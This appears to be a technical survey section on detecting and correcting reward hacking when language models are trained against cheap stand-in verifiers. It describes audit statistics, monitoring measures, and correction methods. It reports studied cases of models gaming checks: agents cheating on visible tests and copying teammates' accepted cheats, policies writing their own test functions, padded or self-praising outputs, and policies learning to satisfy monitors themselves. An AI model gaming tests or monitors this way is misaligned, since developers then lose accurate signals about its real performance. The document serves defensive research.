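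Instructions and the behaviour of other agents also affect how often agents cheat. In Kouremetis's study, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest warning, but four models cheated more under warnings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied teams of agents that could read one another's submissions. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no earlier submissions to read, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Because Vaid varied only what the agents saw, these experiments can identify a cause of cheating at run time, but not in training.

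## Detecting the gap during training and correcting it with a few true checks

The most direct way to check whether a policy is exploiting its stand-in is to run the true verifier on a random sample of the policy's current outputs. Suppose a developer checks 400 outputs that the stand-in accepted and 60 of them fail. The share wrongly accepted is 60 / 400 = 15%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.15 \times 0.85 / 400} = 0.018$, so the 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way.

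An audit of this size can detect a large problem but can't closely track a small one. A rise in the false share from 15% to 20% between two such audits would be within the 5.3-point margin of error for the difference. Halving that margin takes four times as many checks.

To estimate the proxy gap, the developer also has to check some rejected outputs. Suppose the stand-in accepts half of all outputs and 15% of those are wrong. False positives then make up 7.5% of all outputs. If the true verifier would accept 5% of the rejected half, false negatives make up 2.5%, and the proxy gap is the difference, 5 points.

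Random checks can miss a rare exploit entirely. If an exploit makes up a share $s$ of the outputs, the chance that $n$ random checks all miss it is $(1-s)^n$. A developer therefore needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of seeing a 1% exploit at least once, and about 3,000 for a 0.1% exploit.

### Checking high-scoring outputs separately

Training reinforces outputs that score above average, so wrong outputs with very high scores do the most harm. They are also easier to find if the developer concentrates checks on the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose an exploit makes up 1% of accepted outputs and always scores in the top tenth. It then makes up 10% of that tenth, so 29 random checks there give the same 95% chance of finding it as 299 random checks across all accepted outputs.

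The results need reweighting afterwards. Suppose the developer checks 200 outputs from the top tenth, of which 60 fail, and 200 from the rest, of which 20 fail. Simply pooling them gives 80 / 400 = 20%, which is too high because the sample contains far too many top-scoring outputs. Weighting each group by its real size gives

$$0.1 \times 0.30 + 0.9 \times 0.10 = 0.12.$$

The overall estimate is slightly less precise than one from a simple random sample, with a margin of error of 3.8 points instead of 3.2. But for the top tenth, the margin is 6 points instead of 14, because a simple random sample would include only about 40 of those outputs.

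### Why monitoring alone gives no guarantee

Close monitoring of a training run cannot fully replace true checks. Moya and colleagues prove this using a complete training record, with every prompt, output, verdict, gradient and parameter. They compare a case in which every accepted output is correct with one in which some are wrong. Training uses only the stand-in's verdicts, so both cases produce the same record. Any alarm based on that record therefore goes off equally often with or without hacking.

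Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong doesn't help much, because the record doesn't show which ones. So no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct outputs. A KL penalty, for example, limits how far the policy moves but doesn't distinguish wrong accepted outputs from correct ones.

The proof rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the right answers are, but monitors that use knowledge of the task may still work. For example, a developer knows that a single brace cannot answer a mathematics problem, and that information isn't in the training record. The warning signs that take fewer resources to check all depend on this kind of information.

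### Two measures for rubric judges

Mahmoud and colleagues propose two measures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The first, the *exploitation rate*, covers only the criteria that the training judge has just begun to credit. For each criterion with weight $w$, let $N = 1$ if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J = 1$ if all three judges on the reference panel reject it. Then

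$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 4 and 3, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 4, the rate is 4 / 12 = 33%.

With the weak judge, the share of new credit given for criteria that the panel thought the response had not met rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

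The measure probably understates the errors because it requires the whole panel to reject a criterion. It also leaves out errors that the judge makes from the start and keeps making, since it counts only new credits. A rate above zero does not prove learned hacking, because responses vary between checkpoints and a judge will wrongly credit some of them by chance. The trend is therefore more informative than the level. Three frontier models have to mark responses to 300 questions at every checkpoint, 25 steps apart, but this is a small number compared with the roughly 50,000 training responses the policy writes in that time.

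The second measure, the *self-internalization gap*, needs no judge. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten responses to each question, and compute how probable the policy finds each response with and without the rubric in front of it. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the gap is

$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}).$$

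If the value is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much the same way without the rubric as with it.

Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked (came closest to zero) within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint. In medical runs with the weak judge and policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training reward's peak.

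The gap could also shrink if the policy got worse at following a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the weak-judge runs and found that responses written with the rubric in the prompt kept a panel reward of 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science. Longer responses don't explain the shrinking gap either, because length grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

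The measure compares the policy with a version of itself that follows the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap between the two kept shrinking even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy. The measure also requires criteria that a developer can write into a prompt and that the policy can follow, which a stand-in for a laboratory assay doesn't have.

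### Behavioural signs

Some warning signs are visible in the outputs. Tracking output length takes almost no compute, and it would have revealed the failures in the runs of Sun and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues, where outputs became very short.

Length is a poor general test for hacking, though. Responses in the medical run with the strong judge became 2.8 times as long while their HealthBench score improved. Hacked responses can also be of ordinary length, as the padded explanations were in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment. Counting the cited features would have exposed that padding within the first third of training, but only someone who already suspected that superfluous features did not affect the reward would have thought to count them.

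Developers also commonly monitor KL divergence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that this measure adds up changes of every kind, good or bad, so a policy can adopt a flattering tone with little effect on the total. The survey also describes more specific tests. One changes either the format or the content of an output and measures which change moves the reward more. Another tracks the size of the activations in the policy's last layer, which dropped sharply during hacking in one study. However, if developers turn such a signal into a penalty, the policy may learn to satisfy both the monitor and the stand-in.

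Even when the exploit is known, it can be hard to tell when hacking began. In the experiments with deliberately biased rubric judges mentioned earlier, responses got a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined the onset of hacking as the first step where two signals each passed a threshold. The signals were the average difference between scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses that had the feature. For self-praise in instruction following, 12 pairs of thresholds put the onset between steps 478 and 492. For a preferred format, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443.

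The first 60 steps gave some indication of which biases the policy would exploit soonest. In instruction following, the odds that a response used certain favoured words were 1.09 times as high for good responses as for poor ones, and hacking began at step 116. For self-praise the ratio was 0.53, and hacking began at step 478. Ordinary training strengthens features that often accompany good work, so the policy tries them more. A developer can compute the ratio only for a bias that someone has already thought of.

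### Asking the judge again

Instead of running a true check, one can have a language-model stand-in judge the same output several times and take the majority verdict, but this helps only if the errors differ from one call to the next. *VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated five verdicts per item, each wrong 35% of the time. Majority voting raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and on wrong items) from 65.8% to 77.4% when the errors were independent, but did not raise it when all five verdicts had the same errors.

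Real repeated calls are closer to the second case. Hu and colleagues measured an error overlap of 0.78 between repeated calls to one model, 0.54 between variants from one family and 0.32 between models from different families. Adding a verdict from a model in another family improved the decision about seven times as much as calling the same model again.

In a training comparison, majority voting over five verdicts raised the policy's score from 0.613 to 0.643 at nearly five times the cost. The gain was probably modest because repetition removes random errors, which GRPO tolerates fairly well, but leaves systematic errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

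### Stopping early

The simplest correction is to stop training or go back to the best saved checkpoint. This prevents further damage without changing the stand-in, and a KL penalty has much the same effect. However, the best checkpoint is hard to identify. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reward based on the panel's marks fell from 0.379 to 0.360 over 200 steps. A developer would need about 5,000 independent pass-or-fail checks at each checkpoint to distinguish two success rates that close. Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks, or using graded scores as the panel did, reduces the number of checks needed.

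Small declines like this one may not be worth the checks needed to find them. A few hundred checks are enough to make a collapse obvious, such as the one Huang and colleagues saw with their fine-tuned mathematics checker. Early stopping doesn't help if true reward falls from the first step, as it did in Moya and colleagues' simulations when half of the outputs accepted at the start were hacks.

### Refitting the stand-in

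Training can continue if the developer refits the stand-in on true verdicts for the policy's current outputs, as in *DeepSeekMath* and the directed-evolution study. *CoRe* (2026) continually refits a video generator's reward model on the generator's latest samples. With a fixed reward model, the score rose while image quality declined. *CoRe* attributes this mismatch more to the reward model's lack of training examples from the regions that optimisation reaches than to general inaccuracy.

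In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 150 verifiers for robot policies and found that developers there also train cheaper verifiers on people's costly verdicts. They note that what a developer loses by this substitution depends on how far the training data are from the behaviour the cheaper verifier later judges.

A refit can only correct errors that appear in the new sample. An exploit that occurs in 1% of outputs will appear about three times in a random sample of 300, which may be too few examples to learn from, so it helps to oversample high-scoring outputs here too. Refitting can also leave similar weaknesses behind, as it did in the hardened mathematics judge described in *Checking the Checkers*.

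Some methods train or revise the reward alongside the policy without regular checks by a true verifier. *Cooper* (2025) trains a policy and a reward model together on tasks with reference answers, and combines the reward model's outputs with those of a rule-based checker that is rarely wrong when it accepts an answer. The combination worked better than either kind of reward alone, but updating the reward model still depends on outside language models.

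*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged. A separate language model reads recent outputs, mainly those that training is reinforcing, and writes a description of any exploit it finds. Later outputs that match the description lose reward, and the system drops penalties that the policy no longer triggers. This method can respond to an exploit nobody predicted, but only if the separate model recognises it.

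Joint training can also fail badly, as it did when Dash and colleagues let a model judge its own responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns more generally that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often develop the same blind spots. Some verdicts therefore have to come from a source other than the policy and its evaluator.

### Projected audit correction

A developer can also use true checks to change the policy's update directly. Moya and colleagues call their version *projected audit correction*. Let $p = p_G + p_H$ be the probability that the stand-in accepts an output, where $p_G$ is the part from correct outputs and $p_H$ is the part from hacks. Let $g$ be the gradient of $p$, the direction in which ordinary training moves the parameters, and let $h$ be the gradient of $p_H$, the direction that makes hacks more likely. The developer estimates $h$ from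 accepted outputs that fail a true check.

Simply subtracting a multiple of $h$ from the update would make hacks rarer, but correct outputs depend on the same parameters and can become rarer too. The method therefore first removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$:

$$h_\perp = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g, \qquad \text{update} = g - \lambda h_\perp,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Because $h_\perp$ is at right angles to $g$, subtracting it doesn't change how fast acceptance grows. Total acceptance is the sum of correct outputs and hacks, so whatever the correction takes from hacks it must add to correct outputs.

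For example, in a two-parameter model with $g = (3, 0)$ and $h = (1, 1)$, the gradient of $p_G$ is $g - h = (2, -1)$. Ordinary training raises correct outputs at a rate of 6 and hacks at a rate of 3. Subtracting $h$ would lower hacks by 2 but also lower correct outputs by 1. Subtracting the projected direction $h_\perp = (0, 1)$ instead lowers hacks by 1 and raises correct outputs by 1. With $\lambda = 4$, the full update is $(3, -4)$. Hacks then fall at a rate of 1, correct outputs rise at a rate of 10, and acceptance still rises at a rate of 9.

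The theorem behind the method sets these conditions:

- The probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and correct outputs and hacks both remain possible.
- The audits cover every hack that the policy might produce, throughout training.
- The correction stays strong enough, with $\|h_\perp\|^2 / p \ge \kappa q$ for some constant $\kappa > 0$, where $q$ is the share of hacks among accepted outputs.

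Under the first two conditions, hacks become rarer and correct outputs more common whenever $\lambda \|h_\perp\|^2 > h \cdot g$. In the example this means $\lambda > 3$. Adding the third condition gives a bound over time,

$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\, q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right),$$

where $D$ is the greatest rate at which ordinary training pushes up the log-odds of a hack among accepted outputs. The initial share of hacks fades away exponentially, but a remainder of up to $D/4\lambda\kappa$ can persist. If $D = 0.4$ and $\lambda\kappa = 2$, the bound levels off at 5%. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, a fixed stand-in and no false negatives.

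Checking every accepted output is unrealistic, so the developer checks each one with a known probability and divides each failure found by that probability. If the probability is one in four, each failure counts four times. This gives the right $h$ on average, but the estimate is noisy when checks are rare, and a single correction can point the wrong way.

### The last-pair experiment

To test the method, Moya and colleagues gave Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, a rule for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, the input 122112 becomes 211212212112. The stand-in checked only the last pair of the 12 digits. Every prompt also contained a hint in which only the last pair was right, so copying the hint earned full reward.

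They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints, and answers with a wrong last pair. They then trained it for 20 rounds of 16 responses each. The table gives averages over five seeds on new prompts. "Direct subtraction" uses $h$ without the projection.

| Training | True checks per run | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
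| GRPO alone | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted outputs checked | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, one in four checked | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Direct subtraction, all checked | not reported | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Direct subtraction, one in four checked | not reported | 99.5% | 96.1% |

GRPO alone almost eliminated correct answers while the acceptance rate approached 100%. A quarter of the checks was enough to prevent this. Direct subtraction ended at least as well as the projection, so the projection mattered less than the theory might suggest, but it did improve correctness faster. When every accepted output was checked, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

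The setting was favourable to any audit. It had one obvious exploit, the true check was exact, and more than half of the accepted outputs were hacks at the start, so a few checks found many of them. If that share had been 1%, 72 random checks would have had a 48% chance of finding none. The correction was at least as large as the optimiser's step, so the audits strongly influenced training.

### Choosing which outputs to check

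Random sampling is the right way to measure a false share but may be a poor way to correct it. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on two programming environments where about a quarter of outputs were already hacks. In both, the substitute verifier was a weak test rather than a learned model. In the LeetCode environment, for instance, a policy could pass by writing its own test function.

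The method checks whole groups of outputs to the same task, starting with the groups in which the fewest outputs pass. In a group of 16, the only output to pass gets an advantage of 3.75, while each of eight passing outputs gets 0.97. A hack on a task that the policy otherwise fails therefore has the most influence on the update, and exposing it takes only one check.

The reward for a hack that fails the check also matters. A pass earns 3.5 and an ordinary failure earns 0.5. If every pass in a group is a hack and each has its reward cut to 0.5, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that group. Li and colleagues instead give each hack −2.5, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. This reverses every advantage in the group, so training pushes the policy away from the hack.

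With a budget for checking 33% of accepted outputs, this method brought hacking on LeetCode close to zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. Checking individual outputs at random, with the same penalty, left hacking at 46–56% late in training. This is partly because a hack that escapes checking two times out of three earns an average reward of $0.67 \times 3.5 - 0.33 \times 2.5 = 1.5$, well above the 0.5 for an honest failure.

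Scaling up the penalty to account for unchecked outputs makes the average reward correct. In the second environment, this suppressed hacking, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 points lower than with Li and colleagues' method. The other rewards lie between 0 and 1.2, so a single scaled penalty of −5.94 dominates its group and makes the updates erratic. Checking every accepted output gave accuracy within about two points of Li and colleagues' method, which used 28% as many checks.

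This method deliberately picks unusual groups, so the failures it finds can't be used to estimate the overall false share. A developer still needs a small random sample to measure it.

### How many true checks each remedy needs

| Purpose | True checks |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 15% false share to within 3.5 points | 400 per audit |
| See a 1% exploit at least once | about 300, or 29 if it always scores in the top tenth |
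| Track the exploitation rate | 300 responses per checkpoint, each marked by three judges |
| Stop when the self-internalization gap peaks | none |
| Refit the stand-in in the directed-evolution study | 128 per round |
| Apply projected audit correction in the last-pair experiment | 72 to 293 per run |
| Check low-pass groups first on LeetCode | at most about 84 per step |

Projected audit correction needed only 72 checks mostly because the run was short. The model wrote 320 responses, so the checks covered 22.5% of them. The same rate in one of Plesner and colleagues' 100-step runs, with 96,000 responses, would require 21,600 checks. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the true verifier, those would cost about $2,900, compared with $12,800 for judging every response. A longer run might work with a lower rate, because the noise depends on the number of checks as well as their share, but the experiment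 doesn't test this.

Measuring the gap costs far less than correcting it. An audit of 400 responses at the same price costs about 53 dollars, roughly the same as judging the entire run with Gemma 4 26B. When the true verifier is slow or expensive, it therefore makes sense to audit regularly and pay for correction only once the share of high-scoring outputs that are false starts to rise.

### When the true verifier has the same blind spots

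All these methods assume that the true verifier is correct. Suppose the stand-in accepts 100 outputs, 30 of which are wrong, but the true verifier shares many of the stand-in's weaknesses and rejects only 10 of those 30. The audit then gives a false share of 10% instead of 30%. Refitting trains the stand-in to keep accepting the other 20 wrong outputs, and early stopping selects the checkpoint that scores best on the flawed verifier.

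Projected audit correction could even make the hacks that the audit missed more likely. It keeps the growth of acceptance constant, so any probability it takes from the hacks that the audit caught goes to the other accepted outputs, including the missed hacks. Li and colleagues state that they assume a reliable strong verifier whose errors don't depend on the policy.

Reference panels made of language models probably share blind spots. Each of the three models in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of marks. But when compared with medical experts, the unanimous verdict of all three scored 80.5 on macro-F1, about the same as each model alone. We would expect this if the models' errors largely coincide. Disagreement among the experts could also explain part of the result, since human graders get similar scores when compared with each other.

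More checks with the expensive verifier cannot reveal an error it shares with the learned substitute. To find one, the developer needs to check outputs that both verifiers accepted in a different way, such as by expert review of the patch, a new set of tests or a laboratory measurement. If experts examine a random sample of 100 such outputs and find no errors, the error rate among all outputs that both verifiers accepted is below 3% with 95% confidence.
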